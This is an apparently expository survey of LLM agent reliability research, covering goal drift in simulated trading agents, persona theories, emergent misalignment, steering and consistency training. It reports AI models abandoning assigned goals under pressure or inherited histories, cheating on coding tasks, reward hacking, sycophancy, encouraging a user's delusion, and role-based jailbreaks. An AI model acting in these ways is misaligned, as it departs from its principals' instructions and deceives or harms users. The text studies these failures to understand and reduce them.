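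The researchers then pressured an agent with the emissions goal by sending it news of competitors' high returns and emails from pension funds asking for more profit. They also sent unrelated technical questions to distract it and, once it had started to drift, articles praising its new strategy. None of the messages told it to change its goal. Appeals to its helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

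The main score compares the agent with a baseline run that has no pressure:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal, and a negative result counts as zero. If the agent puts 80% into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much larger a share of the final portfolio is in unsuitable stocks the agent failed to sell, compared with the baseline.

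With a system prompt that only stated the profit goal, the four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps. With the emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the drift under the simpler prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager might also think a policy was open to discussion if all the clients complained.

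In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, to build up money, and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, when its context window was still far from full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, even after a temporary phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, mostly bought the right stocks after the switch but kept the wrong ones it already had.

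To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower, so the distance between the goal and the decision explains little. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these strings, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier turns. This second test is less convincing because an agent that copies gibberish can't call its tools and so gets the maximum drift score, although it isn't pursuing the other goal. Most correlations between this test and the original results were also not statistically significant.

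### Taking over a drifting history

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, using a score that looks only at the current portfolio:

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T

G is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total. With $80 million in suitable stocks and $20 million in unsuitable ones, D is 0.5 − 0.5 × (80 − 20)/100 = 0.2. An agent that corrects its portfolio can bring D back to zero, which isn't possible with Arike and colleagues' cumulative score.

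Under the same kinds of pressure, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift over 30 steps. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The profit goal was still in the system prompt.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted on their own, but they continued the drift they inherited and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but often failed to carry it out fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the inherited history contained a 32-step temporary phase with the opposite goal, only GPT-5.1 always reached zero drift within ten steps. The other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong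 ones.

Using a stronger model therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will overcome a bad history. A harness that switches from a cheap model to an expensive one when a job gets difficult may also pass on the history that caused the difficulty. But the result under pressure comes from one drifting run by one model, and another history might have had a weaker or stronger effect. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-5-mini did not recover fully until the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held, so some of the apparent drift was uncertainty about whether to sell.

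In a further test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to the emissions goal without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, although that goal was no longer in their instructions. The record of past trades was enough to sustain it, so a history can evidently guide a model's behavior as instructions do. This effect can also be useful. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

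In tests by Menon and colleagues, a model's tendency to put the system prompt ahead of the user did not reliably predict its resistance to drift. They measured this tendency by following the profit goal with a user message that demanded the opposite. Qwen3-235B was among the best at keeping to the system prompt, but it drifted readily when it inherited a bad history. The Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately when the system prompt changed, even though they had almost always obeyed the user when the two conflicted.

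The setting also affected drift. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patients' deaths pressed it to go by medical need. Most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's history there. Menon and colleagues think that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention that models may prefer one value to another. The direction of drift matters in judging it, since many people would be glad if a hospital's agent drifted towards treating the sickest first.

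Pinning can't solve this problem, because the goal was already in every input. Restarting the agent in a fresh context might solve it, as it did for split requests. The harness would give the agent its goal and a list of its current holdings but leave out the record of past trades. Neither drift study tested this. The list would have to be accurate, and it should include any good reasons for earlier decisions, or the restarted agent may undo those decisions. Compaction can therefore reduce drift by removing a bad pattern, but it can also cause errors by removing facts the agent needs.

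### What no summary can avoid

Some information is lost however well the model writes its summaries. Suppose two customers each agree to a €40 refund, but one asks the shop to wait until she has spoken to her bank. If both conversations are summarized as "customer accepts €40, not yet paid", the agent has the same input in both cases and has no way to distinguish the customer it should pay immediately from the one who asked it to wait.

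Like the Hangman host that had no record of its word, the agent can't be right more than half the time in both cases. Better reasoning doesn't help, because it starts from the same text in each case. This applies to every agent with bounded memory, including a person who works from notes.

Such collisions are unavoidable when the summary is much shorter than the history. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹⁵ possible summaries of 5,000 tokens and about 10⁹³⁹⁷⁹⁴ possible histories of 200,000 tokens, so each summary represents an enormous number of histories on average. But the right next action is the same for most of those histories, so most collisions do no harm.

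Most of the losses that researchers have measured so far occurred far from this limit. A 5,000-token summary can hold about 78,000 bits, and the three rules against cheating would fit in a few dozen words. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lost those rules because the model left them out, and pinning would have kept them. The limit matters more for tasks that depend on almost every line. Salle and colleagues cite an agent built on GPT-5 that relied on compaction. It scored 70.5 on a web-research test, where a few facts settle each answer, but 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on nearly the whole input.

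External storage can raise this limit. If the harness saves both customers' messages, an agent that always reads the last message before paying can tell the two cases apart. It has to do this every time because it can't tell from the summary which case needs checking. With enough storage and time, an agent can also work through a text far longer than its window by reading it in parts and saving intermediate results. The disk then limits its memory instead of the window, but each step still depends on the agent having read the right part.

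## Simulated personas and training a single stable character

An agent that has read the right notes can still respond to them in different characters. Suppose the kettle's owner asks for a second refund, which the shop doesn't owe her, and the agent politely refuses. She then spends an hour writing about her divorce and tells the agent that nobody else understands her. When she asks for the money again, the agent calls her a dear friend and promises to send it, even though the rule against paying twice has been in its input the whole time.

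### Why a text predictor learns many characters

Developers train language models in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents by different authors. The words "I found a wallet" are likely to continue differently in a police report, a sermon and a crime novel, so a model that predicts well has to infer from the text so far who is writing or which character is speaking. In post-training, developers train the model further, mostly on conversations between a user and an AI assistant.

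In 2022, a writer called janus generalized from this in the essay *Simulators*, which compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person walking to lunch, but the laws have no goals. Similarly, a model's rules for continuing text can produce a character with goals, and a different opening can produce a character with different goals. Shanahan and colleagues' twenty-questions example illustrates a similar point.

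Critics of the essay object that predicting text can be harder than imitating the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model can only predict the factors by factoring each product, which is much harder. Training can therefore reward abilities that no author had, and it's unclear from the simulator account whether those abilities would always belong to a character.

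### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, applies this idea to commercial assistants. It claims that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people and fictional robots, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person who uses Claude is mostly dealing with that character, so its traits are a good guide to how the system will behave.

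Some of their evidence is behaviour that post-training is unlikely to reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when a user asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, which ran a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both responses make sense if the model fills gaps in the Assistant's character with details from human characters.

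Training experiments provide other evidence. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. The training had included no examples of this, so a description of the character was enough to change how the model played it.

Studies of models' internal workings also find that post-training reuses much of what pre-training built. For example, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected emotion in the internal activity of base models, which have had only pre-training, as accurately as in post-trained versions. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be biased, because the reused parts of a model may also be the easiest to interpret.

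Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model answered yes in its reasoning but began its reply with "No", then apologised in the same reply and said the sum was true. They guess that it had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "No" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic. This guess is plausible, but it makes the persona theory hard to refute, because the theory can then explain a consistent reply as a persona and an inconsistent one as a persona played badly.

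### Who else might be in control

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant persona explains everything an AI assistant does, and they describe several alternatives. In the "shoggoth" view, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. In the "operating system" view, the model has no goals and runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program. The "router" view falls between these, with post-training adding a simple mechanism that switches between personas. They also consider that another human-like persona may be playing the Assistant, or that the model may be writing a story in which a helpful assistant eventually becomes corrupt.

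On the router view, an agent could contradict itself even if each of its characters were consistent. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever they come up. Bob would honestly say he doesn't know about them, but two questions later the model could switch back to Alice and describe other events from that summer.

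One of their experiments tests whether the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a probability problem) and one it dislikes (a program for poisoning a city's water). They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically gave each side of the coin about 50%.

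The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had evidently spread to other parts of the text. That counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor of text. But it doesn't show that the model has goals of its own, because training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes.

### Behaviour as a mixture of personas

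The idea that context changes the character can be written as a mixture. If k stands for a persona, the probability of a reply y to a context x is

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · P(y | k, x)

The first factor is the persona's weight, which depends on the text so far, and the second is the probability that this persona would give the reply.

Suppose the shop's agent mixes two personas. Persona A, a careful clerk, refuses a second refund 95% of the time, and persona B, an indulgent friend, refuses it 20% of the time. If the customer's messages lower A's weight from 0.9 to 0.6, the refusal rate changes as follows:

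before: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

after: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

The refusal rate falls from 87.5% to 65% although neither persona has changed. The odds in favour of A fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, so by Bayes' rule the messages must be six times as likely to appear in a conversation with B as in one with A.

The agent's own replies also count as evidence. If A starts with a weight of 0.9 and the agent grants the customer's first request, A's weight falls to 0.36, because B is 16 times as likely as A to grant it (80% against 5%). The chance of refusing the next request is then 47%. If the agent refuses the first request, A's weight rises to about 0.98 and the chance of refusing the next one is 93%. Identical agents can therefore settle into different characters after one random choice. The average refusal rate over many runs stays at 87.5%, so it doesn't show this split.

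A good fit to this formula doesn't prove that the model contains a clerk and a friend. A single persona that refuses 87.5% of the time would give the same overall rate. Even the link between one answer and the next can arise without hidden characters. For example, an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The draws have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random beforehand, with every bias equally likely, even though nobody chose a bias for the urn. In the same way, a model that tends to repeat its earlier behaviour could appear to have separate personas.

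### Directions for traits

Researchers have therefore looked for personas inside models. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the pattern of activations that goes with a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extended the method to base models. For each trait, they prompted the model to show it or its opposite, kept the coherent replies that did so, and subtracted one average from the other:

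v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | opposite)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. Steering means adding a multiple of v to h while the model writes, which should strengthen the trait, or subtracting it, which should weaken the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far h points in the direction of v.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers published checkpoints from its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the post-trained model. The researchers conclude that post-training "only tunes" how strongly the model expresses a persona that pre-training has already set.

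This shows that the model can still express these traits after post-training, but not how readily it will do so in ordinary use, since no customer can add a vector to the shop's model.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of single traits. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

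The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from professional roles, such as evaluator and consultant, to roles such as bard and ghost. The model's default character was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the default character's average activations minus the average activations over all the other roles.

Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When a user asked Qwen its name while it was playing a debugger, it normally gave its real name and said it was a language model. With steering, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful role to get around safety training. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies in 65.3–88.5% of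 cases, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the models received the same questions without a role.

The axis also works in base models, where it makes human helpers such as therapists and consultants more likely to appear. That fits the claim that developers build the Assistant from characters the model had already learned. Distance along the axis is only a rough guide to behaviour. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave harmful replies more often.

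### How narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can unintentionally change a model's character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect, and the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

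To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each active in relatively few contexts. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models.

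Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The persona selection model explains this by noting that a malicious person might write insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it. Each training example therefore raises the weight of malicious personas, which also behave badly in other ways. The best evidence for this explanation comes from a method called inoculation prompting. Researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it, so that writing it no longer implied a bad character, and the model did not become broadly misaligned.

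However, fine-tuning seems to change several traits by different amounts rather than swap a good character for an evil one, and the result also depends on the question. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuning worsened answers to some questions more than others, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

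### Training a character on purpose

If bad examples can change a whole character, good ones should be able to strengthen it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested this with 11 personas, including humorous, loving and malevolent ones, on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. Given these statements, a larger model answered prompts in character, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the small model on 10,000 reflections it wrote about its new character and 2,000 conversations it had with itself.

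Researchers tested the personas by telling the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A classifier judged which persona had written each reply. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant, while models trained on a character kept it best on average. The trained models also wrote more coherently than models steered with a vector, winning 78–94% of comparisons, although the judge was a language model.

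In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply, which was therefore out of character, and the character-trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more." The classifier's score (maximum 1) was 0.66–0.84 for models trained only on the larger model's answers and 0.86–0.95 for those also trained on their own reflections and conversations. This kind of stability matters to a company that switches models in the middle of a conversation, but the test covered only one further reply.

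Maiya and colleagues report that character training has little or no effect on general ability unless the persona calls for it. Their scores mostly fit this, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% after training on either of two benevolent personas. The model also gained more than ten points on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences. The malevolent persona reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on general knowledge questions from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably because the persona's statements instructed the model to mislead people.

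Developers can also introduce the character earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding text about the desired persona from the start of pre-training. After pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. Early text may make a character easier to bring out, but it doesn't seem to replace the later training.

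### Checking for change during training

Measuring persona features during training may reveal a problem before it shows in behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and harmful examples. The model began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were harmful, though the behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

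The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests. However, Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for. Their method would be less reliable at warning of an unfamiliar problem, because a developer would first have to recognise that a feature matters.

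Brief further training largely reverses the misalignment. After 35 training steps on secure code, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%, and after the same number of steps on correct health advice it was 0.5%. The reversal was incomplete, however, because the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code at the end of a longer run.

Steering repairs less of the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered that rate only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Yet steering also raised its honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above the 56.3% it scored before fine-tuning. A model can apparently become more honest than it was originally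 and still give many harmful answers.

### Putting limits on activations

Constant steering affects every reply, including those that were fine. Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which intervenes only when the model moves too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 8, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the typical position of the default character and applied the cap to 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

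The cap reduced harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall results on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. But an attack that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. Lu and colleagues chose the cap's settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

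They replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on. In one, a user had come to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With the cap, Qwen discussed the question more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

Capping requires access to the model's activations, so a shop that rents its model can't add a cap. The shop can instead pass distressed customers to a human and have the refund tool enforce the payment rules.

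### Long conversations and unfamiliar roles

Whether a character lasts seems to depend more on the conversation's subject than on its length. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three target models stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing tasks, but all moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. A shop's agent is therefore probably safe from this drift while it looks up orders, but at greater risk when a customer describes a personal crisis.

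The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written, so ordinary requests should bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen agreed to play a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it had moved back into the Assistant's range, but it still answered the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

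Characters assigned by a prompt are less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed explanation is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. The location of the persona description may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that reverted to another identity when their persona was no longer in the system prompt, even though its description was still in the conversation. A harness should therefore check that it restores the persona to the system prompt after every restart.

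Neither Lu and colleagues nor Maiya and colleagues tested whether a trained character stays stable when an agent works for weeks with notes, tools and repeated summaries. Lu and colleagues used simulated users and models that either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Their conversations lasted 15 turns, which is very short compared with a programming job of several hundred steps, and Maiya and colleagues' follow-up test was shorter still.

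### One durable character or a likelier one

Some of these findings suggest that post-training selects a durable character. In the coin-flip experiment, the Assistant's preferences influenced even the user's lines, and Maiya and colleagues' trained characters mostly persisted when the models were directly told to drop them. If so, a developer who trains the right character can rely on it in untested situations.

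The other view is that post-training only makes one character more likely, and the evidence favours it for the open models tested so far. Role-based prompts often led models to stop acting as the Assistant, and a small amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour in either direction. Training doesn't consistently make models less responsive to personas either. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), the average effect of a persona's attributes on a model's answers ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its base-model level after training. In OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened 157 of 171 effects, though the effects of gender weakened. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Larger commercial models get more post-training and may be more stable, but outsiders can't inspect their activations.

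A short test can't distinguish a durable character from one that is only very likely at the start. In the mixture, suppose each message from the customer is six times as likely in a conversation with the indulgent friend as in one with the clerk. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in the clerk's favour, two messages make the friend the likelier persona. If they start at a million to 1, it takes eight messages, and a five-message test would make the clerk look perfectly stable.

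A better test would keep increasing the pressure and plot the refusal rate. If training has only changed the odds, the rate should eventually fall towards the friend's 20%. If it levels off far above that, under many kinds of pressure that the training never included, the character has a limit that context doesn't easily change. The test should then return to ordinary requests in the same conversation. A durable character should recover at once, while a mixture should recover gradually, because the old messages still count as evidence until new ones outweigh them. Qwen's partial recovery after playing the broker looks more like the mixture, but it is a single conversation.

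Testers could also measure several traits in the same run, such as refusals, tone and whether the agent claims to be human. These should change together if the model switches between whole characters. If they change separately, as honesty and harmfulness did in the steered Llama model, then "persona" is a convenient name for a set of separate habits, and training that stabilises one may not stabilise the others.

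## Training models to be consistent across wordings and choices

A customer can change what an agent does just by rewording a request, without putting any pressure on its character. Suppose she writes "Refund the €64 for order A173" and the agent pays. In another run from the same starting point, she writes "I'm not sure if the €64 for A173 is something you could look at", and the agent thanks her, explains the returns policy and pays nothing.

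Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, found this pattern in email assistants. They rewrote requests in several styles and kept only the versions that still asked for the same thing. On ToolTalk, a benchmark that requires every correct tool call in a conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 52.7% of conversations with the original wording. Success fell by 22.4 percentage points when requests were indirect and by 13.9 when they were formal. The agent mostly failed by leaving work undone, and its rate of wrong actions hardly changed. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%.

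Some of the loss on ToolTalk may come from rewording of any kind, because a plain, concise rewrite meant as a control lowered the score by 9 points. But the benchmark also restored the correct history before each turn, so a misreading in one turn could not affect the next. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that in ordinary use it could.

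A fixed seed doesn't solve this, because the new wording changes the probabilities. Neither does memory if both runs have the same notes. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the search tool ranked the right email first for every version of a question, but the model still answered the indirect version wrongly. Better retrieval did help with long-winded requests, which lowered accuracy by 26 points with a keyword search and only 3 with a search trained to identify which words matter.

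Restricting an agent's tools limits the effect of rewording a request. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents recovered well from tool errors and timeouts, but their sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models and benchmarks. They suggest that paraphrase matters less in τ-bench's airline tasks because a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls. The remaining sensitivity comes from the model's weights. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models group prompts internally more by shared words than by shared meaning.

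### Pairing inputs that should get the same answer

Consistency training uses pairs of inputs that differ in some way the model should ignore, and penalises differences in how the model responds. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They started with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and made a wrapped copy by adding an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A".

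The first method, developed earlier by Chua and colleagues, matches answers. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give that answer to the wrapped one. The second matches activations before the model has written any of its reply. Its loss is the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h(wrapped)ₜ,ₗ − h₀(clean)ₜ,ₗ‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The loss covers only the ending that both prompts share. Before training, the researchers tested the idea by copying activations from clean prompts into a small model while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

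The table shows what the two methods did to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
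| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Matching answers almost eliminated one set of jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that only looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this. They report that matching activations had almost no effect on harmless requests. That fits most of their models, but Gemini's XSTest score fell by 8 points. The test has only 86 questions, so chance could explain the fall.

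Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, fell only slightly in Gemini because it already resisted most suggestions. Gemma 3 27B improved from 67.8% to about 80% with either method, without losing general knowledge. Training on the model's own answers mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU score fell to 66.4%.

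A model trained this way learns to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, good or bad. So for the jailbreak training, the researchers kept only harmful requests that the model had refused when they came without a wrapper.

### Later work on consistency training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many faults, including sycophancy and contradictory factual claims, are failures of one kind. Each answer may look fine alone, and the fault shows only when somebody compares answers. They distinguish two requirements:

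invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Here f is the model and g is a change to its input. Adding "please" to a refund request should not change the agent's action, which is invariance. Lowering the order price from €64 to €46 should lower the refund by €18 too, which is equivariance.

An agent could satisfy the first requirement perfectly by passing every customer to a human. To avoid this, Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with an ordinary objective that rewards useful answers. They leave open how often consistency training makes a model too rigid for tasks where context should matter. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model stops following cues without learning which ones it should follow.

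In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven consistency methods. Matching activations reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in how a task is scored, by 55.2 percentage points on average, but increased sycophancy by 18.8 points. Matching answers increased sycophancy by 10 points.

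The two studies' models behaved differently before training, which may explain why this result seems to contradict DeepMind's. Gemini and Gemma usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, whereas the models that Africa and Mani had made sycophantic often flattered the user on those too, so they were trained to repeat the flattery. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens bad behaviors that vary from one prompt to another and strengthens stable ones. Ordinary post-training gave some protection. Across all the methods that had a model label its own training data, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

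They also ran a control in which a model trained on its own answers without selecting or comparing them. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so some of the benefit of the label-based methods probably has little to do with consistency. But the average reduction was only 7.1 points, far less than matching activations achieved.

The effect of consistency training also depends on what the model is trained to match. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested four targets, two of them new, against a wider range of pressures. In one test, a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns, which normally leads the model to write as if it were distressed. Training it to match answers nearly eliminated this behavior, while all three methods that match internal states made it worse. Training against one pressure sometimes helped with another.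 For example, a model trained to match answers on jailbreaks also became less sycophantic.

Forcing the model to reproduce one particular answer may be stricter than necessary. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compare how often a behaviour occurs under the wrapped and clean prompts. If a model picks the biased option in 40% of its answers to the wrapped prompt and 5% to the clean one, their method rewards it for lowering the 40% towards 5%. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards answers to paraphrases of the same question for resembling each other, and can add a reward for being correct. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, apply the idea to translations in 26 languages, with a penalty that keeps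 the model close to its original behaviour.

Most of these studies concern misleading cues. Training against ordinary rewording has had more modest results. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several instruction wordings, and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still as large as 40–57% of performance. Penalizing differing answers made two of the models more consistent on the kinds of task they had trained on, but that advantage disappeared on the new ones.

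The simplest method, which shows the model many wordings but uses only one in each training step, usually worked as well as any other. It raised the smallest Llama model's score on the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. When one step mixed all the wordings of an example, the different wordings pushed 57–64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that larger models may behave differently.

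### What rewarding success does to variety

Reinforcement learning on task success also makes models more consistent, even when developers are not aiming for consistency. Attempts that pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, earn a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If the success rate on a task rises from 70% to 95%, the variance of the outcome falls from 0.21 to about 0.05.

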